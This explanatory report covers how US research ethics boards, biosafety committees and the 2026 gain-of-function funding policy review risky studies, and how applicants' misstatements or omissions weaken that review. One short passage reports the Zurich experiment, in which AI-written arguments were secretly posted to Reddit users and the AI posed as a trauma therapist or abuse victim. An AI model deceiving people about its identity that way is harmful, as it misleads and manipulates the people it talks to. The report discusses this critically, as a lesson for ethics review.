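# How institutional review constrains risky research, and how misstated applications undermine it

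## What review boards are and how they judge an application

An institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in many countries, must approve research on people before it starts. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews laboratory work with hazardous or genetically modified biological material. Each works from a protocol, the written plan of a study, and can approve it, require changes or refuse it. Researchers must keep to the approved protocol. Members judge the study from the applicant's description and seldom see the work itself. A misstatement is anything false, incomplete or outdated in that description, whether deliberate or not. It can lead a committee to approve a study different from the one it reviewed.

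### Where the boards came from

American IRBs exist because researchers misled their subjects. In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama began a study of untreated syphilis. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, they enrolled 600 Black men, 399 of them with the disease, and told them they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments. The researchers did not collect informed consent, which is a person's voluntary agreement to take part after hearing the purpose, procedures and risks. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943. The men with syphilis were not offered it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions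 to set up an IRB if they wanted federal health money for research on people.

In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers deceived their subjects. An institutional review board (IRB) helps protect subjects by having a committee read the research plan before the study begins. But the committee also depends on researchers to describe their plans honestly.

The same act created a national commission to work out what ethical research requires. Its answer, the Belmont Report, appeared in 1979, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission named three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot fully do so. Beneficence means doing no harm, and making benefits as large and harms as small as possible. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who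 benefits from it. Boards still examine the matching parts of a protocol: consent, the balance of risk and benefit, and the choice of subjects. The commission conceded that its principles could not settle every dispute. For instance, it held that withholding information a person needs for a considered judgment shows a lack of respect "when there are no compelling reasons to do so", a qualification that studies rely on when they deceive their participants.

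In 1991, HHS and 14 other federal departments and agencies turned these ideas into one shared set of regulations, according to HHS's *Belmont Report*. The regulations are known as the Common Rule. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) contains the current text, which was revised in 2017 and is numbered 45 CFR 46 in the government's online code of regulations.

Biosafety review has a separate origin. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the dangers of splicing genes from one organism into another, then a new technique. According to Granted's *NIH Wants to Retire the Rulebook Biology Has Used Since 1976* (2026), they worried that an engineered organism might escape, with unknown consequences. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued its Guidelines in 1976 and made IBCs the local bodies that apply them.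 The Guidelines still cover only recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so work with a dangerous but unmodified virus can fall outside them.

### Who sits on a board, and what gives it power

An IRB has at least five members. One must have a mainly scientific background, one a mainly nonscientific background, and one must have no tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer questions about it but takes no other part in the review. The board is responsible for noticing when a protocol goes beyond its members' knowledge, and may then invite an outside expert, who cannot vote.

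IBCs have a similar make-up, with at least two outside members, and NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) states their conflict-of-interest rule in nearly the same terms. For example, nine voting members attended the February 2026 meeting recorded in VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System's *IBC Minutes* (2026), most of them research scientists or physicians and two of them community representatives.

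GAO counts about 2,300 IRBs in the United States, run by some 1,800 organizations. Most of the boards belong to universities. But independent boards, which have no link to the institutions that do or sponsor the research, reviewed 48 percent of research on certain investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. Some policymakers worry that these boards earn more money by reviewing more research.

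A board's power comes mostly from federal funding. An institution that wants federal money for research on people signs an assurance, a written promise to follow the Common Rule, and must certify that an IRB has approved each study that is not exempt. Federal agencies may not fund a study that fails the requirements, and they can cut off support if an institution materially breaks them. The law covers more than federally funded research in medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own IRB regulations for trials of drugs and devices, including trials that companies pay for themselves.

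Employers add their own rules. At one South Carolina hospital, the biosafety committee must approve every laboratory study, however it is funded, according to VA's *Biosafety Committee*. NJIT's *Policy on Biosafety* (2023) extends committee review at the New Jersey Institute of Technology to infectious agents and other hazardous material, whether or not they are genetically modified. Many journals also refuse a paper on human subjects unless its authors state that a committee approved the work, which gives researchers a reason to apply even where no law requires it. But a journal's refusal comes too late to protect people who have already taken part.

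These sources of power leave gaps. Privately funded research that involves no FDA-regulated product can escape the federal rules entirely. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, described an undercover test in which GAO investigators invented an IRB, advertised it, and received a real company's request to add a clinic to a trial of invasive surgery. Because the company paid for the trial itself and used no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have approved the request without registering anywhere. When the investigators did register it with HHS, the department listed it without checking whether the details were true. New registration rules followed in July 2009, but in 2023 GAO still cited privately funded research on new surgical techniques as an example of research outside the federal requirements. A technology company that experiments on its own users with its own money is usually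 in the same position, unless a state law applies. Pathogen research has a similar gap. Jones Day (2026) reports that the US government, in its July 2026 policy on dangerous biological research, acknowledges that stopping such work at all US entities would take new legislation.

Under the Common Rule, university officials may block a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve a study without the IRB's approval. Some committees elsewhere can only advise, which can leave the final decision to the researcher. At the University of Zurich, for example, the faculty ethics committee's recommendations did not bind the researchers who secretly tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users in 2024 and 2025.

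### An invented application

Suppose a psychologist at a US university has a federal grant to study how easily confident strangers talk people out of correct answers. She plans to recruit 400 adults through a survey website and put each one in a twenty-minute group chat about everyday health questions, such as whether antibiotics cure a cold. On the consent page, she tells them that the study is about how people discuss health online and that everyone in the chat is a volunteer like them. In fact, two of the others are her assistants, who follow a script and argue for the wrong answer. After the chat, she explains the deception on a second page, gives the right answers and lets people withdraw their data.

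In the terms of Oregon State University's guide for applicants, *Research Involving Deception*, her false statement about the volunteers is deception, and withholding the real research question is incomplete disclosure. The university applies the same guidance to both.

### Does it count as research on people?

The Common Rule applies only to research with human subjects, so the first step is to decide whether a study qualifies. The eCFR text defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. It defines a human subject as a living individual about whom the investigator obtains information through interaction or intervention, or handles identifiable private information. Changing someone's surroundings for research purposes counts as an intervention. The chat study meets every part of these definitions.

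The project counts as research because the psychologist has described an experiment. The purpose of an activity depends on her intentions, which only she knows at the outset. If she had presented the same chats as training for the website's moderators, with no plan to publish, the university might have told her that she needed no review. The regulation also excludes journalism, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and national security operations, so much depends on the stated purpose in those cases as well. For mixed cases, the Belmont Report sensibly calls for review if any element of the activity is research, but a reviewer can apply that rule only to elements that appear on the form.

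The grant proposal would be useful to compare with the application, because the psychologist had to promise her funder a finding. But the 2017 revision of the Common Rule dropped the requirement that IRBs review the proposal.

### Exempt, quick or full review

Some research on people is exempt from most of the rule. The exempt category closest to the chat study covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to cause significant lasting harm, and the investigator must have "no reason to think the subjects will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing". The study must also meet one of three conditions on its data: the records do not readily identify anyone, a leak would not reasonably threaten a person's legal position, finances, job, education or reputation, or an IRB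 carries out a limited review of the privacy arrangements.

A study that uses deception falls outside this category unless participants agree in advance to being unaware or misled about the study's nature or purpose. The psychologist's consent page has no such warning, so her study is not exempt. She could add one, but participants would then be looking for a trick, which may ruin the experiment. A board weighing this sort of trade-off has little to go on except her opinion.

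The condition about offense and embarrassment depends on what the investigator has reason to think. If she ran a small pilot and three people left the chat angry, she has reason to think the study may offend participants, but reviewers will not know that unless she mentions the pilot.

A study that is not exempt goes to expedited or full review. It qualifies for expedited review if its type of research is on a list that HHS publishes and it involves no more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the probability and size of any expected harm or discomfort do not exceed what people meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. In expedited review, the board's chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, can approve the study without the rest of the board. If they think it should be rejected, they must send it to the full board, which meets with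 a majority of its members present, including a nonscientist, and decides by a majority of those attending. The board chooses how to tell its other members about expedited approvals.

The list includes research on individual and group behavior, so whether the chat study qualifies depends on its level of risk. People argue with strangers online every day about colds, and also about whether to stop chemotherapy, but a board would be rash to call the chemotherapy argument minimal risk when the strangers are working from a script. The psychologist knows the full script, what her assistants may say when a participant departs from it, and whether "everyday health questions" will still describe the topics by the fourth week. If the application contains only two mild sample questions, a single reviewer will probably approve it with little scrutiny. Oregon State University notes that deception studies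 can fall under any of the three levels of review, and it sends the full board any request to skip the usual debriefing, which includes an offer to withdraw data.

### The criteria for approval

Section 46.111 requires the IRB to find that a study meets every criterion on a fixed list, whether one member or the whole board decides. The table compares the chat study with the general criteria in the eCFR text.

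| Criterion (45 CFR 46.111) | Question for the chat study | What only the psychologist knows |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design keeps risks to a minimum | Would milder topics or fewer participants answer the question? | How any pilot went |
| Risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge | Is some embarrassment and brief misinformation worth the finding? | Which finding she is really after |
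| Selection of subjects is fair | Why these adults, from this website? | Whether she will screen for people who are anxious or easily swayed |
| Researchers will seek informed consent, as far as section 46.116 requires | Does the consent page say enough? | Whether the live page matches the one she filed |
| Researchers document consent, or the board waives that | Will a click do in place of a signature? | Whether anyone can enter the chat without clicking |
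| Someone monitors the data for safety, where appropriate | Who can stop a chat that goes badly? | Whether anyone reads the chats as they happen |
| Privacy and confidentiality have adequate protection, where appropriate | Where do the chat logs go? | What the logs hold, and who else has a copy |

If some of the participants are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the study must include additional safeguards for them.

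A board can check some entries in the right-hand column directly but can only infer others. A member could compare the live consent page with the filed one in two minutes. Nobody can inspect the finding the psychologist actually wants, although her grant proposal and earlier papers would give some hint of it.

Under the second criterion, the IRB should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study yields as risks. A propagandist could use a tested method for talking people out of correct beliefs about medicine, for example, but the board is supposed to set that aside. The Belmont Report said that members of the larger society should recognize the longer-term risks of new knowledge, but the Common Rule does not give IRBs that job. One argument for the restriction is that the regulation's own example of a long-range effect is an effect on public policy, and a committee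 free to count those effects could block a study because its members disliked where the results might lead. Still, the restriction means that the danger of misuse may never come up, even if an applicant answers all of the IRB's questions truthfully and in full.

### Waiving or altering consent

The chat study cannot meet the ordinary consent requirements, which include an explanation of the purposes of the research and a description of the procedures. The psychologist needs the board to bend them. Section 46.116 gives it two ways to do so. A waiver of consent lets a study go ahead without informed consent. An alteration lets the researcher leave out or change some of the listed elements, and this is what she would ask for, since her participants do agree to take part in something. Both have the same five conditions:

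1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The researcher could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
3. If it uses identifiable private information or biospecimens, the researcher could not practicably do without the identifying details.
4. The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

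The first condition repeats the judgment about minimal risk, so a mistake there carries over. On the second, the psychologist argues, plausibly, that people who know about the planted assistants will not behave naturally. But she may have tried a version without deception last year that worked tolerably well, with weaker results, and the board won't know unless she tells them. For the third, she must explain why she needs to keep usernames in the chat logs, and the answer depends on a planned analysis that the board has not seen. For the fourth, the board has to imagine how people will feel when they learn the truth. The fifth concerns the debriefing page. Reviewers can read it, but participants who close the browser early will never reach it, and she knows from earlier studies how many do.

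An alteration of consent also may not change the general requirements for consent, one of which is that people get the information a reasonable person would want in order to decide. A strict reading leaves little room to deceive people about anything that would change their decision. Oregon State University likewise tells researchers not to deceive subjects about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Its applicants must also describe the alternatives to deception they considered and why they rejected them, any earlier use of deception in similar research, and any harm that resulted. Even self-serving answers are useful to a reviewer. If an applicant writes that nobody was upset in earlier studies, the board can compare that claim with the published papers, and an investigator can later hold it against the applicant.

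When an earlier wording of the regulation was in force, expert advisers to HHS wrote that IRBs struggled to decide whether and how to apply the criteria for a full waiver.

*The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, an interview in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, gives a real reviewer's view of a similar problem. In it, the bioethicist Samia Hurst discusses the Zurich experiment. She would have gone through much the same list: that the risks were only of the sort people face in daily life, that no other scientific method could answer the question, that the knowledge was worth the loss of consent, and that participants would be debriefed and could withdraw their data. She would also have required permission from the forum's moderators, as researchers ask a school's administration before running a study there. But she said she might not have foreseen that the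 AI would pose as a trauma therapist or a victim of abuse, and she thought posing as a therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category. A reviewer working from such a list could miss this without also asking what the accounts would claim to be.

### After approval

Once the board approves a protocol, the psychologist must follow it. Suppose that in the third week her assistant finds that participants give way faster when he says he is a nurse, and she wants to add this to the script. She must file an amendment, which is a change to an approved protocol, and wait for the board's approval before using it, unless the change removes an apparent immediate hazard to a subject. A minor change can go through expedited review, but whether this one is minor is debatable, since false medical authority may raise the risk. The board can consider that question only if she files.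 If she sees the change as a small improvement in wording, she may not file, and the approved protocol will no longer match the study even though nobody meant to deceive the board.

A study that needed the full board must return to it for continuing review at least once a year, but a study that went through expedited review does not have to unless the IRB decides otherwise and records its reason. A low estimate of risk at the start therefore means that fewer people read the application and, by default, nobody has to look at it again.

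A board can also learn of problems through reports of harm. If a participant stops taking a prescribed medicine because of something an assistant said, this is very likely an unanticipated problem involving risk to a subject. The institution must have written procedures for promptly reporting such problems, and any serious or continuing noncompliance, to the IRB, its own officials, the funding agency and the federal Office for Human Research Protections. The board can suspend or end its approval. But the participant has to complain, and whoever hears the complaint has to connect it with the study. In most cases that person will be the psychologist or someone who works for her.

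The Common Rule gives IRBs some ways to check research directly. A board may observe the consent process and the research, or have a third party do so. It must also have a procedure for deciding which projects need someone other than the researchers to confirm that nothing material has changed since the board's last review. That procedure covers changes after approval, not whether the original application was true. For the chat study, a board could tell the psychologist that a staff member would join as an ordinary participant, without giving the date, and then send one in the third week. The nurse would come up within twenty minutes. The regulation doesn't require a board to do this for any particular study.

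### How a biosafety committee's questions differ

A university's institutional biosafety committee (IBC) would review a virologist's work but not a psychologist's. The review would have almost nothing to do with consent, because the people at risk are laboratory staff and nearby residents, most of whom have not enrolled in a study.

According to a template for committee minutes from NIH (2026), members consider which organism or toxin the project involves, how easily it causes disease, where the genetic sequences come from, what changes the researcher will make, and which manipulations, such as centrifuging or injecting animals, could expose a worker. The committee then sets a biosafety level from 1 to 4, which determines how strictly the laboratory must contain the material. It also reviews training and medical precautions such as vaccination. Under the NIH Guidelines, experiments that clone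 the most potent toxins require approval from NIH as well as the IBC before they begin. A gene therapy trial needs an IBC to review the modified material and also needs an IRB to review the risks to patients. NIH (2018) proposed trimming some of the IBC's duties to focus its work on biosafety.

Much of this is easier to check than anything in the chat study, because reviewers can look at training records and see whether a safety cabinet's certificate is current. The template recommends a formal way to verify that a researcher has met the conditions of an approval, such as an inspection by the biological safety officer before work may start. It also has a section for the results of laboratory inspections since the last meeting.

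The applicant knows things about the biology and the plans that the committee does not. If the virologist writes that a deletion has left the virus unable to replicate, members can ask for the data, but the data may be unpublished and come from the virologist's own lab. Members can inspect the room where the work will happen, but not experiments that haven't been done yet. The current Guidelines set no term for an approval, so committees differ in how long they rely on the first description. In February 2026 the committee at VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System voted to approve projects for three years at a time, but kept yearly review for projects that require dual-use screening, which checks for work that someone could use to cause harm. Members who favored the longer term argued that applications rarely change from year to year and that researchers would submit amendments if they did.

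### What the 2026 draft biosafety policy would change

NIH has proposed to replace the Guidelines with a policy that would cover all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards. The draft is in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on August 19. The comment period closed on October 19, and NIH had not published a final version by early December 2026. The new policy would take effect six months after the final version is published, so the Guidelines remain in force for now.

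The table is based on NIH's (2026) comparison of the old and new rules and on a summary of the draft by CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. The Risk Groups in the table rank organisms by how dangerous they are to people, with 4 the most dangerous.

| | Current Guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What brings work under review | Recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Known or potential risk to human health from disease-causing agents, modified organisms other than plants, toxins or prions |
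| What the institution gives NIH | Registration of its IBC, with yearly updates | A signed assurance, which NIH must approve and which lasts up to four years |
| Approval by one member or a few | Not allowed | Allowed for listed lower-risk work |
| Less strict containment | NIH must approve | NIH must approve first requests for Risk Groups 3 and 4; the IBC decides for Risk Group 2 |
| Length of approval | Local committee decides | Up to three years, then a new application |
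| Serious incidents | Report within 30 days, and at once for certain exposures | Notify NIH within 24 hours, with a full report within 30 days |
| Access to incident reports | Through freedom-of-information requests | Institutions post them online |

The largest change is in scope. The policy would require review of projects based on their hazard, whether or not they involve gene splicing. It would cover all such work at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH does not fund.

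The draft could help committees catch some misstatements but make others easier to miss. Researchers would need approval before any change that could affect the original safety assessment, and institutions would have to report to NIH any failure to obtain or keep IBC approval. Outsiders could compare the incident reports with the committee's minutes, which institutions already have to post for meetings held since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. A former lab member could check what the committee was told against what happened in the lab. But delegated review would let a single member approve work with, for example, "well characterized cell lines". The applicant reports whether a cell line is well characterized, and one reader is less likely than ten to question it. The delegated reviewer may refer a project to the full committee, but this helps only if the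 reviewer doubts the application.

The draft also includes a national center to collect and analyze incident data. Institutions could send it confidential reports of near misses, and NIH would not use these for enforcement or funding decisions as long as nothing had escaped and no one had been infected.

All this takes staff time. When NIH consulted campus safety professionals before writing the draft, participants said that smaller institutions would struggle more with a wider scope because they have fewer resources (NIH, *CSHEMA Summary*, 2026). A small college may have more projects to review and the same part-time safety officer to check them. The policy would still not cover institutions that take no NIH money, and NIH has asked only how it might encourage them to comply voluntarily.

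## How the United States reviews dangerous biological research

An IRB protects the people who take part in a study, and a biosafety committee focuses on the laboratory and its surroundings. Some biological research could also harm people far from the laboratory. In two studies published in 2012, researchers altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in research on respiratory disease. An IRB had nothing to review, because the studies had no human subjects. A biosafety committee could assess whether the laboratory would contain the virus, but the findings would still be published in a journal. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), which drew on published sources and interviews with eight experts, found broad agreement that such work is risky. An altered pathogen could escape by accident, or someone could use it as a weapon or follow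 the published method to make one.

### The rules up to 2025

The federal government built a separate system of review in stages. Its 2012 policy had funding agencies look for dual-use research of concern, which is life sciences research whose results someone could misuse to do serious harm. A companion policy in 2014 required institutions that received federal life sciences money and worked with any of 15 listed agents and toxins to set up an institutional review entity (IRE), a committee that identifies and assesses such research. In 2017 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advised departments to conduct a review before funding any project likely to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. In May 2024 OSTP replaced all three documents with a single policy, due to start on May 6, 2025. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote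 that the new policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and types of experiment that need review. The day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy and called for agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The replacement policy came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

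GAO reports that by July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects to the departmental review that OSTP recommended in 2017. Three became acceptable for funding after the researchers changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding. In roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the agents and toxins listed in the dual-use policies. Most of that work probably fell outside the narrower 2017 category. The small number of referrals may mean that projects in that category are rare, or that investigators and agency staff seldom recognized them. Outsiders have little basis for deciding which explanation is right, because HHS agencies publish only part of what they know about the results of their risk reviews.

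### What the 2026 policy prohibits

In its July policy the United States Government (2026) bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. A project falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". In general terms, the outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful
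- weakening immunity to it, or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive, spread or disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent

The societal consequences could include lost trade in a farm commodity or a surge of patients that impairs the health system. The release of dangerous information can also count.

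"Potential" DGOF research is work that could lead to one of these outcomes and could have such consequences. Agencies may fund it only after a review confirms that it is not DGOF research. The policy defines "potential" by what experts in the field would generally expect. The outcome must have a "non-trivial likelihood", so a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The line between prohibited and reviewable work therefore depends partly on the difference between a substantial and a non-trivial risk, but the policy never defines "substantial".

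Suppose a virologist wants a federal grant to test a new drug against a virus that infects cattle. The test may produce drug-resistant virus. If that is her aim, and the resistant virus could badly damage the beef trade if it escaped, agencies are not allowed to fund the work. If resistance would be a side effect, and the chance of it is modest but real, the project is potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and needs review. If experts would think resistance highly unlikely, the project does not need review. The best evidence of how likely resistance is may come from her own earlier tests, which she may not have published.

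Under the 2014 policy, a reviewer could start by checking whether the virus was on a list of 15 agents and toxins. The new policy replaces that list with an assessment of risk, whatever the organism. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the provision for borderline cases because no set of lists could cover everything that biologists may come up with. This flexibility is a real advantage, but estimating risk, unlike checking a name against a list, requires somebody who knows the experiment, and at first that is usually the applicant.

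The policy also bars agencies from funding life sciences research in "countries of concern", or research outside the United States by institutions or individuals of concern. Applicants must name their key personnel, including foreign collaborators, and officials can compare those names with a government list.

### From the investigator's answer to a funding decision

The process begins with the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. Before applying for federal money, she must decide whether the project meets the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research and confirm her answer in an attestation, a signed statement that carries penalties if it is false.

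The investigator's institution must appoint an official contact for DGOF matters, who certifies that each application for federal funding is accurate and truthful. The institution also attests that the proposal has been through an evaluation and that the investigator's answer is correct. The policy does not specify how the contact should determine whether an application is accurate. At a large university, one official could receive many proposals in fields from plant genetics to virology, and may end up certifying little more than that the forms are complete.

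If the investigator answers no and nobody disagrees, the proposal competes for funding as usual. If she thinks it may be DGOF or potential DGOF research, she and the IRE must complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before she submits it. If an agency then considers funding the project, she and the IRE must also prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place, and better containment alone would not satisfy this requirement. The plan must also include safeguards, such as cybersecurity, limits on who can enter the laboratory and advance notice to journals.

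An IRE needs at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to review such work, and none may have a conflict of interest with the research under review. The United States Government encourages institutions to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee but does not require either. All five members could therefore be colleagues of the applicant, whereas an IRB needs at least one member with no tie to the institution. The IRE also helps to write the assessment that later reviewers will read. This lets its members ask awkward questions while the design is still easy to change, but it also makes them partly responsible for the document, so they may be slow to find fault with it afterwards.

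The funding agency passes the assessment and the plan to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single federal body that serves every agency. Its members are to be government officials and subject-matter experts, in fields including microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. The ITPRB must provide their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not state whether the names will be public. The ITPRB may ask the investigator and the IRE for more information and should, where practicable, make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the material. In a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when the research is critical to national security, the head of an agency can request a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days.

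The ITPRB only makes recommendations, and the funding agency decides. The policy does not state whether an agency may fund a project against the ITPRB's advice. Intelligence, defense and law enforcement agencies must have an opportunity to share what they know with the ITPRB, which gives it an advantage over a university committee. The ITPRB might therefore learn that a collaborator has undisclosed links to a foreign weapons program, which the IRE would probably never hear about.

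### After the money arrives

An experiment can become DGOF research without anyone planning it, because the definition covers work that achieves one of the seven outcomes as well as work that seeks it. The policy therefore requires investigators to keep evaluating their research and to stop in these situations:

| What the investigator finds | What she must do |
|---|---|
| A funded project that never went to the ITPRB now looks like potential DGOF research | Halt the research, complete an initial risk-benefit analysis with the IRE and inform the funding agency |
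| A project that the ITPRB reviewed has become riskier | Halt the research and notify the IRE, the institution's DGOF contact and the funding agency, which determine whether the plan needs changes or the project needs more review |
| Any project may now be DGOF research | Halt the research immediately and notify the IRE, the contact and the agency within 24 hours |

For projects that went through the ITPRB, the IRE must check at least once a year that the investigator is following the mitigation plan and that the plan is still adequate. The funding agency must approve any changes to the plan. The policy does not specify whether the yearly check involves a laboratory visit or only a report from the investigator. Without a visit, the IRE would only be comparing the investigator's report with her own earlier account.

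The IRE schedules no checks of a project with a negative attestation, so the investigator must notice if the project changes. A "no" deserves more scrutiny than a "yes" because it means that fewer people look at the work later, as with a low estimate of risk in an IRB application. Similarly, the 24-hour limit helps only once somebody has recognized the problem. A technician or graduate student may well be the first to see an unexpected result. Institutions must train researchers on DGOF research every year, but the policy sets up no separate channel for junior team members to report to the IRE or the agency.

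### Checks on a false "no"

An investigator who wants to avoid this review has a motive to answer no, and an honest one may answer no because she has misjudged the biology. The policy includes several checks against both dishonest and mistaken answers.

Agency staff must review the attestations for every proposal being considered for funding, and look for DGOF or potential DGOF research that the investigator and the institution missed. This should catch a scientist who describes a risky experiment in full and calls it safe. Staff are much less likely to catch one who leaves the experiment out, because they are reading the proposal she wrote.

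The ITPRB may also audit a random selection of negative attestations, up to 25 percent a year, but it could audit none without breaking the policy. Even at the maximum rate, a false attestation would have a three-in-four chance of escaping selection in a given year. The policy also does not specify what an audit consists of. An auditor would learn little from rereading the proposal and more from documents that the laboratory produced for other purposes, such as its application to the biosafety committee, its progress reports and its earlier papers. If the virologist told the biosafety committee that she expected drug-resistant virus and told her funder that she did not, the two files would reveal the contradiction. An IRE could make the same comparison in an afternoon, before the proposal leaves the university.

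The policy is also unclear about which attestations the ITPRB will receive. One passage has agencies send it the positive and negative attestations "on all potential DGOF research" and on international research of concern. Read narrowly, this covers only proposals that someone has already identified as risky, so a false "no" that fooled the agency, the kind of case most important to catch, would never enter the pool for audit. The passage on audits refers to "all negative attestations", which suggests that the government intended the broader reading. Agencies should settle this in their guidance.

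Agencies must keep their attestation records so that OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget can audit them. OSTP may also review a sample of studies to check whether agencies apply the policy consistently.

An investigator or institution that violates the policy can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The United States Government lists as violations both a deliberately false negative attestation and a failure to recognize and report DGOF research that arises unexpectedly, so even an honest mistake may be penalized. An agency may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's own, which gives universities a reason to check more carefully what their staff sign. Funding recipients must also confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which helps the government bring fraud claims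 under the False Claims Act.

Outsiders will have less information about these reviews. The ITPRB must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, with sensitive details left out. IREs must keep records that demonstrate compliance, but the policy does not require them to post minutes, which biosafety committees now do. In January 2026, GAO recommended that HHS publish the results of its risk reviews and the steps researchers took to reduce risk, but HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

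### Work that the policy does not reach

The ban and the review apply to federally funded research. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must also evaluate its other life sciences projects against the definitions and report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF research to its main federal funder once a year, but it does not have to stop that research. A company with no federal money does not have to report such research. The government strongly encourages equivalent oversight, however, and warns that failure to provide it may count against the company if it later seeks federal funds or contracts. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of certain dangerous agents and toxins regardless of who funds the work. The Congressional Research Service notes that private research is generally subject to no other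 federal policy of this kind. An interagency group is to explore ways to close the gap.

The policy also exempts purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern. The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. OSTP will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration did not prohibit funding for such work.

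Most computer models of viruses endanger nobody, and a design alone cannot infect anyone, so there are good reasons not to send every model to a national review body. But the exemption is hard to reconcile with the policy's own definition of societal harm, which includes harm from information. A computational team could publish a dangerous design without any DGOF review, and a laboratory with no federal funding could then make it. The exemption also gives applicants some control over what reviewers see. An applicant could submit the design work as one project and plan the laboratory work for later, so a reviewer of the first proposal should ask what she intends to do with the designs.

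A separate White House policy, dated November 5, 2026, adds a check outside the institution. It requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders for dangerous sequences and report suspicious ones. A supplier therefore sees what a laboratory orders, regardless of what the investigator has attested. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it also doesn't cover buyers without federal funding.

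### Objections and the government's reasons

Some scientists who want stricter control of pathogen research are uneasy about the new policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long argued for tighter rules, thinks the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies carry it out, as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, describes the earlier policies as complex and subjective, and the new one as "a single, clear standard", in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

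The policy is a single one, but Lipsitch has the stronger argument about clarity. Two competent virologists could disagree about whether a risk is substantial, non-trivial or negligible, and the policy gives no worked examples. Vague terms also weaken enforcement. If the virologist answers no and her drug test produces resistant virus, she can say that she judged the chance to be very small. To show that her attestation was deliberately false, an investigator would need evidence of what she believed when she signed it, such as an email or an unreported pilot study. An IRE can help by having applicants write down their estimate and the data behind it, which can later be compared with the laboratory's records.

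Others object that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the policy covers broad categories of research and that shutting them down would impede the response to infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe rather than risk prohibiting it. Better facilities would reduce accidents but would do little to stop someone from copying a published method.

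It is hard to establish how much the ban would weaken preparedness. Seven of the eight experts whom GAO interviewed thought that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the experts split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. One said that scientists had used it to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly for vaccine testing. Another said that countermeasures respond to threats found in nature, so laboratory-made threats have no practical use. The departmental reviews give the microbiologists some support, because for two of the four projects that NIH referred, the reviewers concluded that no feasible, less risky method could answer the same question.

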